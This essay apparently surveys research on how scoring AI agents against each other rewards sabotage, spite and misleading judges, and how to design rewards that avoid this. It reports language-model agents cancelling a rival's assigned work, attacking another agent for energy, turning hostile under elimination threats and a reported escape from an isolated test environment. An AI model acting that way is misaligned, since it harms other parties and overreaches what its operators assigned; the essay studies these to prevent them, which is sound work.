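Some developers train a population of agents and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. Suppose a population has 20 agents, and copies of the top five replace the bottom five. The agent in 16th place will be replaced unless it moves up, and making the agent in 15th place fail works as well as improving. This is true even if each agent's reward counts only its own results, because the replacement step compares the agents' results.

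Agents can't affect each other's scores if the trainer tests each one separately, but they can in a league, where they play each other. In a league of two-player matches scored by points, an agent can't affect most of its rivals at any given moment, as in Ireland's separate markets. If the trainer compares each agent in a league of 20 with the average of the other 19, an agent gains only 1/19 as much when its opponent loses a point as when it scores one itself. If the league counts only wins, an agent gets a win every time its opponent loses a match.

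Populations like this could also favour harm that benefits relatives, because a successful agent soon has copies. Suppose five of the 20 agents are identical and the rest are unrelated to them. The formula for poisonous bacteria gives each of the five a relatedness of −1/3 to the outsiders. Selection would then favour one of the five giving up its own chance of being copied if doing so ruined the chances of more than three outsiders. It would need to recognise its copies, which might be easier for AI agents than for bacteria if identical models behave identically.

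*Evolutionary search* works similarly, but often on something smaller than a whole model, such as the instructions a developer gives the model. A program makes many variants, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. When it tests each variant alone, no variant can harm a rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes ordinary training as the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but says evolutionary methods could become more relevant.

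The same applies when developers or customers keep whichever model scores highest on a leaderboard. If the models take the same test separately, each can raise its rank only by improving its own score. If people vote between two models' answers, neither model can make the other's answer worse, but either can mislead the voters.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that competing for an audience can encourage language models to mislead it. When they trained models to win over simulated customers and voters, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Keeping competitors apart therefore removes their incentive to harm each other, but they can still gain by misleading whoever judges them.

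### Would an agent want its rivals to fail?

An agent might delete a rival's files for several reasons. It might want a high score and delete files only when that helps. It might have learned a habit of clearing out unfamiliar files before starting work. Or it might be spiteful and want the rival to fail as an end in itself. The training algorithm reinforces all three equally, as long as deleting files raises the agent's advantage.

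The motives lead to different behaviour when the agent works beside others and nobody compares their scores. An agent that only wants a high score then has no reason to delete their files. An agent that deletes out of habit will still delete files that look like the ones it deleted in training. A spiteful agent will also look for other ways to make its neighbours fail.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours any motive that leads to high-scoring behaviour. An agent might want the score itself, want high scores as a means to some long-term goal, or have a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to work well together.

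Zero-sum games are especially bad at distinguishing the desire to win from the desire to make the opponent lose, because one player's win is the other's loss. In tic-tac-toe, for example, every result rewards the two motives equally. Training agents on separate tasks doesn't distinguish them either, because a spiteful agent with nobody to harm scores as well as any other.

An agent can harm its copies without being spiteful. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that an agent that cares only about the reward for its current task would readily inform on another such agent if that earned it a reward. This selfishness could be useful, because an agent rewarded for monitoring others has no obvious reason to cover up for them.

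*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives four ways training might produce a spiteful motive. The most direct is that wanting others to fail leads to high scores. If only the agent with the highest score survives, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores. This is the only one of the four that depends on comparing agents.

Spite could also benefit an agent by making its threats believable. Suppose two agents each choose whether to insist or yield. If only one insists, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both insist, they lose 2 each. An ordinary agent will yield to an opponent that is certain to insist, because 0 is better than −2.

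Now suppose one agent counts every point its opponent gets as half a point lost, and every point its opponent loses as half a point gained. If its opponent insists, this agent counts yielding as −2 and insisting as −1, so it insists. It also insists if the opponent yields. If the opponent can predict this, it will yield, and the spiteful agent gets 4 points. The strategy fails if the opponent can't tell that the agent is spiteful, and two agents like this each lose 2 points every time they meet.

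An agent could also learn spite by imitating people, whose writing and behaviour contain plenty of revenge, including revenge that does the avenger no good. Finally, a useful tendency might spread to situations where it does only harm. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a cheat forever. If nobody cheats during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being too harsh.

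*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that natural selection may have favoured aggression, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders in humans, and that training could favour such traits in AI systems if developers select them by relative performance. But it lists, among questions that remain largely unanswered, whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance.

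Training seems more likely to produce harmful tactics than spite. To make an agent delete a rival's files, the algorithm only has to strengthen a tendency to delete files. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that varied training tends to favour broader motives, because narrow drives do badly in unfamiliar situations. Training on many different games might therefore favour spite, but it could just as well favour a desire to win or to score highly.

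The tactics and the motive probably would not always appear. An algorithm can reinforce only what the model tries, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which groups of language models played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while groups of Gemini models often fell below 60%. The same kind of selection can evidently affect different models quite differently.

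Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed that a language model is best thought of as an author who can play many characters, including the assistant that users meet. If so, rewarding sabotage might teach the model a tactic and also make it more likely to play the sort of character who sabotages colleagues, and such a character might well bear them ill will. Spite would then be more likely than if training only reinforced tactics, but this is a conjecture about what training would do.

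Even a good account of training might not predict an agent's eventual motives. Macé and colleagues point out that developers would have to know which drives form early in training and how those drives later become lasting goals, and they are unsure that either is possible. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that agents may change their motives after training, by reflecting on them or by influencing one another. An agent that learned to sabotage only to raise its score could later come to value the sabotage itself, or give it up.

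## Do people and AI agents harm rivals when they are scored against them?

Training may have unpredictable effects on an agent's motives, but researchers can still observe what people and AI agents do when a rival's failure raises their own score. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear argued that a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay encourages both hard work and sabotage. An employee who wins a promotion gains the whole gap, whether by doing better or by making colleagues do worse.

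### What a bigger prize does

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested the argument on 336 students, who played 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. The employer usually chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and each loser's. Each worker then bought some effort, which raised their own output, and some sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Luck raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won.

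Suppose all three workers care only about money and make the same choices. Luck covers a range of 120 units, so one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. One more unit of sabotage raises it by just as much, because it sets both rivals back by a unit. If the pay gap is Δ, either unit is worth Δ/120 to the worker. A worker already supplying *e* units of effort pays about *e*/35 for the next one, while a worker already committing *s* units of sabotage pays about *s*/10. Workers should keep adding both until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

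*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12

With the largest gap in the experiment, 192, each worker should supply 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage. Each worker has two colleagues, whose sabotage cancels 32 of the 56 units.

The students moved in the predicted direction, but not as far. The table gives the changes compared with equal pay.

| Gap between winner's and loser's pay | Extra effort | Extra sabotage | Change in output per worker |
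|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.1 | 4.4 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 13.4 | 5.3 | +2.8 |
| 144 | 17.6 | 6.4 | +4.9 |
| 192 | 20.9 | 8.2 | +4.7 |

At the largest gap, workers put in about 21 more units of effort, and their colleagues destroyed about 16 more. None of the changes in output was statistically significant at the usual threshold. For each unit of the gap, effort rose by 38% of the predicted amount and sabotage by 49%, so widening the gap worked out even worse for employers than the theory predicts.

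In the basic version of the experiment, workers on equal pay still committed 5.7 units of sabotage on average, although they had to pay for it and gained nothing. One reason may be that the instructions called the two choices only "A" and "B". When the choices were called "work" and "sabotage", the average under equal pay fell to 2.3. Under unequal pay it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be chance, so the word "sabotage" seems to have deterred people mainly when they had little to gain.

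When employers offered higher total pay, workers put in more effort but did not reduce their sabotage. More effort repays a generous employer and also improves the worker's chance of winning, whereas less sabotage only repays the employer.

### Judging a rival's work

Employees can rarely destroy a colleague's output, but they can often comment on it. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students in groups of eight spent half an hour printing letters and putting them in hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the envelopes of the other seven and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same, as did a postal worker hired to give a neutral assessment.

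All students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups, the best producer also won $25. In one version of this contest, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, the students' pay and chance of winning depended on the average of all eight assessments, seven of which came from their rivals.

| | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
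|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the supervisor decided who got the bonus, it raised students' output by about one envelope. When rivals' assessments counted, output was lower than with no bonus, and rivals credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did.

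A student who wanted only to win should have reported zero for everyone, since there was no penalty for doing so. Students reported zero in only nine of about 280 counts. But fewer than half of the counts were accurate, compared with almost 80% when there was no bonus. Students undercounted mainly those who were ahead of them. A rival with four more envelopes than the student counting typically got credit for three more. This fits the earlier argument that, in a contest for one prize, harming the leaders helps a competitor most.

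Carpenter and colleagues think output fell because students expected their rivals to miscount their work. Only 60% of students in these groups expected a correct count, and once the researchers controlled for this expectation, the fall in output disappeared. But they asked about it at the end of the session, when students who had done badly may have been looking for an excuse.

Students also marked each other down when the supervisor decided and their own assessments affected nobody's pay. They credited rivals with almost one envelope fewer than the postal worker did, whereas with no bonus they had been slightly generous. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition provoked an emotional response, and calculate that this response could account for 47% of the marking down when rivals' assessments did count. This is the closest thing to a spiteful motive in these two experiments, but the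 evidence is thin. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and people may judge work more strictly during a contest.

People do similar things outside laboratory experiments, in which students may treat sabotage as part of a game. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings from Threadless, a website whose members enter design contests and rate one another's entries anonymously. Members didn't enter every contest, so we can compare the ratings they gave when they were competing and when they weren't.

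Less skilled entrants overrated their own designs but did not mark down their rivals. More skilled entrants increasingly marked down their closest rivals but rated entrants who posed no threat leniently. Riedl and colleagues point out that a low rating lowers a good design's score more than a poor one's. A strong entrant is also better placed to benefit from a close rival's fall.

Skilled designers became more likely to enter again after others marked them down, while less skilled designers became less likely to. This goes against the worry that sabotage drives the most skilled people out of contests, at least when the only harm is a bad rating.

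### Two agents and one release system

The most direct test on AI agents is *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026). Two copies of a language model shared a simulated system for testing software before its release. Each had 12 rounds to get its own release through a series of checks, and both needed the same limited pool of machines. The system let either agent cancel or restart the other's work, but each agent's written instructions assigned it only its own release, and nobody told either agent to interfere with the other.

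The reward combined an agent's own score with its lead over the other:

reward = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × (50 + (own score − other's score) ÷ 2)

If λ is 0, the agent's reward depends only on its own score. If λ is 1, the reward is 50 plus half the agent's lead, so the agent gets half a point for each point it gains and half a point for each point the other loses. The two agents' rewards then always add up to 100, which makes the contest zero-sum. At λ = 0.5, the agent gets 0.75 points for each point it gains and 0.25 points, a third as much, for each point the other loses.

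Suppose λ is 1 and an agent is about to score 0 while the other scores 100. The losing agent will get a reward of 0. If it cancels the other's work, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50, although it has achieved nothing.

Kanchi varied whether the reward was competitive, whether the prompt listed interfering with the other release among the agent's possible actions, and whether the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. Each of three models did 52 runs in every combination of these conditions. The table gives the number of runs with interference.

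| Reward | Interfering in the prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score only | Listed, with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the payoff was stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 3 runs without the competitive reward and in all 52 with it. When the payoff was not stated, competition had a statistically clear effect only on that model. Under a competitive reward, stating the payoff clearly increased interference in all three models.

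The agents' written reasoning suggests that they interfered to earn the reward. In 88% of the interfering actions, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent, and in about half it wrote out the calculation. Written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but how often the agents interfered also suggests this motive. An agent that simply wanted the other to fail would have had just as much reason to interfere when only its own score mattered, yet none did in 156 runs where the action was listed but no payoff was stated.

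The nine runs with interference under the non-competitive reward are harder to explain. The agents may have cancelled the other's jobs to free the shared machines for themselves. Some also seem to have misread their situation, since they cited relative standing in 6 of the 13 interfering actions under this reward.

Gaining a resource probably mattered more in Kanchi's other simulation. Two agents each had a security incident to resolve, and both needed the same single slot to do it. An agent could get the slot by downgrading the other's incident. Agents did this 44 times, and in 43 of those cases the other agent was keeping them out of the slot at the time. When the prompt listed the action and its effect, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 9 of 10 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in all 10. Removing the competitive reward might not stop this kind of harm, because the agents would still need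 the slot.

### Agents that did not interfere

In the software system, no model interfered when the prompt left that action off the list, even under a competitive reward and with the tools to do it. A competitive reward may therefore do little harm if the agent doesn't think of harming its rival. Or, when the list did include interfering, the agents may have taken that as a sign that it was acceptable. Kanchi measured the effect of the list but does not claim to know how it changed the models' decisions.

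This result is less reassuring for training than for a single use of a model. The three models had 312 runs in total with a competitive reward and no listed action. That many runs would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand, but a training process with many thousands of attempts could find and reinforce it. The zeros for GLM-5 are also less reliable, because it often returned no text in these runs. In the security simulation, it interfered once in ten runs with no listed action.

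Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across the two simulations. However, at least 20 of those runs did not list interfering as an action. The best comparison is therefore the version of the security simulation that stated the effect of interfering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 9 of 10 runs there, while each newer model interfered in none of 10. With only 10 runs, each newer model's true rate could still be as high as 26%, but a rate near 90% is very unlikely.

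The newer models noticed the opportunity to harm a rival. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called it a "tempting shortcut" and turned it down because it would hurt the other participant. About 88% of the refusals gave reasons of harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose work it was. Claude Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, so its restraint is weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra also never interfered in 30 runs of the security simulation, possibly because it returned no text on more than 90% of its turns.

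The set-up made harm unusually attractive. There were only two agents, so no bystanders shared the benefit of harming a rival. Kanchi also started one agent behind the other, and that agent never finished its own release in 1,247 runs of the software system. A skilled player could have finished, but the models may have interfered because they found no other way to improve their reward.

A later version of the security simulation partly addresses this objection, because both agents had enough time to resolve their incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 of those the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 24 runs, and the other agent missed such a deadline in 14 of them. GLM-5 interfered in only three, with no missed deadlines.

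### Debating to survive

Language models can also harm rivals with words. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time discuss a task over several rounds. In one version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored how much boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery their contributions contained.

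| Task | Ordinary debate | One survivor | One survivor, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a checkable answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Proposing research on an open question | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition had the largest effect where no answer was clearly right. It also lowered the share of correct answers on the first task from 24% to 20% and cut the factual accuracy of the essays by about half. The fair judge, which commented on each proposal's quality after every round, reduced the hostility but did not always improve the results, since the share of correct answers dropped to 10%.

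Boasting made up most of the increase, followed by inflammatory language and then attacks on rivals. This may explain why the scores changed little when Ma and colleagues increased the group from four models to ten. A larger group reduces the benefit of attacking one rival, but not the benefit of boasting.

In another version, the models voted for the worst proposal, similar to how the students assessed one another's envelopes. As the group eliminated members round by round, the models increasingly criticised opponents to protect themselves. The votes still broadly matched an independent ranking of the models' abilities, so quality seems to have influenced the voting a good deal.

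The models showed little sign of lasting ill will. When the researchers told them after the debate that they had won, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 praised their rivals about 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 40% of the time, but it nearly always praised them when told that it had lost. However, these are questionnaire answers, and models may answer politely however they behaved in the debate.

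The experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of the threat of removal, because the prompt introduced both at once, along with a single winner and the term "zero-sum". That combination could reasonably be read as an invitation to play a ruthless contestant.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's

A cleaner way to measure how much weight a model gives to its lead is to offer it choices between its own points and a rival's. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight models. Each model chose one of four options, was then told whether it was ahead or behind, and was finally told what its rival had supposedly chosen. It could change its choice each time.

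The last column of the table applies the exchange rate from earlier to one of their sets of options. For each option, it shows how much a model would have to value a point its rival loses, compared with a point of its own, for that option to be best.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead | Best if a rival's lost point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | Less than 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
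| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | More than 3/4 |

A rival's points didn't matter under the rules, so a model maximizing only its own total should always choose A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, giving up one point to get ahead. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that greatly reduced its rival's points, even when they reduced its own. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to what the rival did, while Grok-3-mini mostly tried to increase its own points.

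These choices are hard to interpret. In a similar set of options, A gave the model 5 points and its rival 7, while B gave them 4 and 2. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral Small as cooperative for choosing B on grounds of fairness, but suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ethical reasons for choosing B may hide a competitive motive. The same choice can't be evidence of both motives, and a model might also pick B because 4 and 2 looks like a sensible compromise.

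One case does look like a wish to see a rival lose. With those same options, a Qwen model switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its rival. C gave it 1 point and took 1 from the rival, so the model gave up four points to be two points ahead. B would have given it the same lead for a loss of only one point, so giving up three more only lowered the rival's score. This could be retaliation or a mistake. Ramamoorthy and colleagues chose the case to illustrate envy, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

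No real rival gained or lost anything in this game. The researchers also gave the models envy questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and several models described being outdone as infuriating or hard to bear. These answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, because the questions come close to asking it to answer as someone who feels envy.

### Contests in which harm did not pay

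Harmful behaviour is not always a good way to win. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament in which ten models posted memes to simulated online communities and could see one another's scores. The harmful option was an offensive meme, such as one that mocked a disability. It could attract many votes, but moderators might remove it.

| Finishing position | Model | Offensive choices | Final score |
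|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 68,781 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 87.5% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 91.7% | 32,465 |

The three least harmful models took the top three places, and nine of the ten models would have scored higher without their offensive choices. Both results follow mostly from the rules, which made the offensive meme the worse choice on average for every event. The tournament shows that models can choose harm even when it lowers their expected score, and that those models then lose. It can't show that markets reward good behaviour in general.

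The memes also hurt the people they mocked, not the other contestants, so the tournament is only indirect evidence about harming rivals. Still, models with below-average scores chose offensive memes about as often as those with above-average scores, so falling behind did not seem to make them less scrupulous. The threat of elimination had a clearer effect. When Sakib and colleagues tested the models one at a time and made continued participation depend on results, all ten chose offensive memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. They traced this mainly to the rule that low scorers would be eliminated. That makes it more likely that the threat of elimination, and not only the competition, caused some of the hostility in the debates.

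Language models can also cooperate when their rewards allow both to gain. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and paid what it bid, as in Tullock's contest. Two agents that each try to earn the most in a single round will both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. When the prompt described a repeated game and explained how to cooperate, the agents lowered their bids together. If both bid 0.1, each would earn 0.9.

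The agents bid low largely because of the prompt, which stated that everyone would gain from lower bids and recommended signalling this with a low bid and punishing anyone who took advantage. Without that advice, agents in repeated games changed their bids only slowly. When told to consider only the current round, they bid about as selfishly as theory predicts. The reward also counted only an agent's own earnings. If each agent had instead tried to maximize its lead over the other, the stable bid would have been 1 and both would have earned nothing.

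### Agents trained to compete

In these experiments, researchers described a contest in a prompt and tested how already trained language models responded. None of the experiments trained a model on a relative reward, so the results reflect whatever the models had learned about competition, rules and fairness in earlier training. A model that refuses to sabotage a colleague when a prompt offers points for it might still learn to do it if training rewarded sabotage thousands of times.

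The Pong players described earlier come closer to the test we need, because their training differed only in the scoring. But they could harm each other only by winning points. A better test would train copies of a language model in a shared environment, rewarding some for their own scores and some for their lead over the others, and then have both kinds work alongside other agents with nobody comparing scores. If the copies rewarded for their lead still interfered with other agents, they would have learned a habit or a motive that persists after the competition ends.

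## How can a reward compare agents without paying them to harm each other?

Comparing agents rewards harm only if an agent can change the scores its own is compared with. A trainer can therefore keep ranking agents but change which of them meet, so that none can affect the scores it is ranked against. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld worked this out for tournaments in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

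Oesterheld's example is a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. People submit strategies, every strategy plays every other, and the organiser ranks them by total points. Suppose a player can occasionally make its opponent lose 100 points, without losing any itself and without the opponent noticing.

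If strategies are ranked by points, one with 900 points can move up a place by using the 100-point penalty on an opponent with 950. It would be worth giving up a few points to do this. If each strategy instead earned a dollar per point, penalizing an opponent would gain it nothing. If all 40 entrants used the penalty once in every match, each would lose 3,900 points and the order would stay the same.

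Oesterheld considers the obvious solution, paying by the point, impractical. People would earn money just for entering, and charging a fee to prevent that might bring the tournament under gambling law. The organiser also can't stop people from admiring whoever comes first.

### Playing one group and competing with another

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each strategy plays every member of the other group, but the organiser ranks it only against members of its own. A strategy can still make an opponent lose 100 points, but that opponent is in a different ranking, so the strategy gains nothing.

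The same idea would help the two firms that earned nothing when each made 6 units to stay ahead of the other. In Ireland's separate markets, a direct rival's loss counted for less because the rival was one of many firms in the average. If the average leaves out the direct rival, the rival's loss no longer raises a firm's reward, so each firm does best by making 4 units and earns 16.

The split removes only what a strategy gains by lowering the scores it is compared against. A strategy would still take the 100 points if it got to keep them. The matches also have to be separate, because if opponents carried a budget from one match to the next, a strategy could bankrupt an opponent that its rivals still had to trade with.

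With 40 entrants, each strategy plays 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives 19, but each group has 20 members.) If results against different opponents vary independently, this makes the random error in a strategy's average about 40% larger. The loss of precision matters most in small tournaments, where a strategy also gains most from harming an opponent.

Outsiders can also undo the split. If the organiser publishes the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a single winner. If the organiser publishes only the scores, people may treat the group winner with the higher score as the real champion. Entrants who care about being the overall winner again have a reason to harm their opponents.

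Publishing only each strategy's distance from its group's winner would make this harder. But if both groups contain the same simple strategy, such as one that never cooperates, an outsider can use it to line up the two scales. Publishing only the order of finish would hide more, but then nobody could tell a close second from a distant one.

Splitting the entrants also leaves them with a reason to gamble. A strategy that scores 100 one time in ten and zero otherwise averages only 10, but it may win more prizes than one that reliably scores 90.

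### Reviewers who judge their rivals

Scientists face a similar conflict when they review papers for a conference to which they have also submitted. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, reviewers can improve their own chances by marking down other papers. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes existing checks, such as not giving a paper to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, as insufficient to prevent this.

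The best-studied remedy resembles Oesterheld's. The organisers divide the authors into two groups, have each group review the other's papers, and choose which papers to accept separately within each group. A dishonest review then can't help the reviewer's own paper. The main drawback is that the best person to judge a paper may be in the same group as its author, and so be unable to review it.

Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, worked out how much partitioning worsens the match between reviewers and papers. They scored each reviewer-paper pair by how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. A random split keeps at least half of the highest possible total score on average, because any reviewer and author land in different groups slightly more than half the time.

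A more careful split does better. Suppose each person reviews one paper. In the best assignment, a chain runs from each reviewer to the author of the paper they review, until it returns to the first person. If the chain has an even number of people, putting neighbours into opposite groups preserves every match. An odd chain must lose one match, so the method drops the weakest.

In *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues tried both methods on 911 papers from a 2018 machine-learning conference. The random split lost 16–19% of the total expertise score, depending on how many papers each person reviewed, while the careful split lost 3–6%. The score is only a proxy for review quality, but the results suggest that reviewing can be kept honest without losing much expertise.

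The students who undercounted one another's envelopes would have had no financial reason to do so if the researchers had split each group of eight into two groups of four, with a bonus for each. That might not have stopped them completely, since they also seemed to mark each other down slightly when their assessments affected nobody's pay.

### Keeping agents apart

The most thorough remedy in AI training is to give each agent its own copy of the task, as in most published descriptions of GRPO. An agent then can't lower another's score or take anything the other needs, so it can't harm the other to improve its relative score or free up resources. Separate copies take more computing, and the agents get no practice at working alongside others.

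Separation can also fail. Kanchi cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

When agents have to share an environment, a trainer could use Oesterheld's split. Each environment would hold one copy of the model from group A and one from group B, and the algorithm would compare group A copies only with group A copies in other environments. A copy that deleted its neighbour's files would get the same score and the same advantage as if it had left them alone.

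Larger comparison groups protect better against attacks on a single rival than against a crash that ruins everyone's work, so they work best when each environment holds only a few agents. If 64 copies work in 32 pairs and the trainer compares all 64, an agent that crashes its server ruins only one rival's result.

However, a large group does little to protect the strongest contestants. Oesterheld notes that if only two contestants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part. Offering several prizes instead of one could protect the strongest. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* describes a model in which adding prizes can shift sabotage towards weaker contestants. This helps the organiser pick the best but doesn't stop the harm.

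### Scoring against a fixed standard

A trainer can also avoid comparing the agents. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting models by absolute performance when the candidates interact. For example, instead of copying the top five of 20 agents, the trainer could keep every agent that reaches a fixed score. Making another agent fail would then not help an agent reach that score.

The standard can also come from earlier versions of the model. If they averaged 0.8 on a task, the trainer can reward a new version for scoring above 0.8, and nothing the new version does will change that number. But if the new version plays a zero-sum game against an earlier one, it still gains from its opponent's failure, even though the opponent no longer learns.

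A fixed standard doesn't adjust for bad luck that affects everyone. If a slow server cuts every copy's score to 0.5, a comparison within the group rates them all as average, while a standard of 0.8 penalizes them all. The standard also becomes too easy as the model improves, so someone has to keep raising it.

### What absolute scoring leaves in place

An AI agent scored only on its own results can still gain by harming another agent if the victim is using something the first agent needs, just as a male langur can gain by killing an infant.

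*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a simple video game called Gathering. Two agents earned one point for each apple they collected, and the apples grew back after a while. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Hits earned no points, but two of them removed the other agent from the game for a time.

The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the other agent for longer.

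Suppose an agent can collect at most ten apples in 100 steps, and only ten grow in that time. Two agents sharing them get five each. If one spends five steps removing the other for 50 steps, it loses about a quarter of an apple and gains about 2.5. If 20 apples grow, each agent can already collect its maximum of ten, so removing the other gains nothing.

Some language models attack for resources even when nobody scores them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated two agents side by side, each with little energy left and no way to get more from their surroundings. Each agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while two Claude models never did.

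These models are now old, and the percentages are consistent with only six trials for each. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. The agents were not trained in the simulation, so the attacks reflect tendencies the models already had rather than behavior they learned from a reward there.

Kanchi's agents also interfered with each other in a few runs when the reward counted only each agent's own score, possibly to free the shared machines. A trainer could remove that gain by reserving machine time for each agent, so that an agent couldn't gain a machine by cancelling another's job. The freed machine would stay idle until the agent it was reserved for needed it. This wastes computing time, and agents often share machines to avoid that waste.

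Another option is to stop agents from cancelling each other's jobs. Kanchi argues that organisations can't do this reliably on a large scale, because they assign work by the hour but grant permissions by role and change them slowly.

### A share in others' success

The remedies so far remove the reward for harming others but don't add a penalty. Under a fixed standard, an agent that deletes a neighbour's files out of habit loses no reward. Macé and colleagues suggest also rewarding agents for benefiting others, which would reduce the reward of an agent with such a habit.

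Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how large the reward for others' success has to be. Each agent kept a proportion *s* of its own score and received the rest of its reward from the others:

reward = *s* × own score + (1 − *s*) × average score of the others

If *s* is 1, the agent is rewarded only for its own points. With *n* agents, setting *s* to 1/*n* gives everyone the same team reward. For values between these, an agent values another agent's point at (1 − *s*) ÷ (*s* × (*n* − 1)) of its own. This fraction plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, because harming another agent raises an agent's reward only if it gains more than that fraction of what its victim loses.

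Willis and colleagues first trained seven agents to work for themselves, then gradually lowered *s*. In one game, the agents collected apples from patches that never recovered once an agent took the last apple. They stopped stripping the patches when *s* reached about 0.29. In another game, apples grew only if an agent cleaned a river, and the agents did best overall when *s* was about 0.25. One agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' apples.

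At those values, another agent's point is worth about 0.4 of one's own in one game and about 0.5 in the other, so the agents in the river game had to value each other's success about as much as animals in Hamilton's theory value a full sibling's. But both games tested whether agents would look after a common resource, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on rivals.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows that a large enough transfer of reward between agents always resolves a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better by cooperating but individuals are tempted not to. But an agent that gets most of its reward from others' work may become lazy, and it can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents keep as much of their own reward as cooperation allows.

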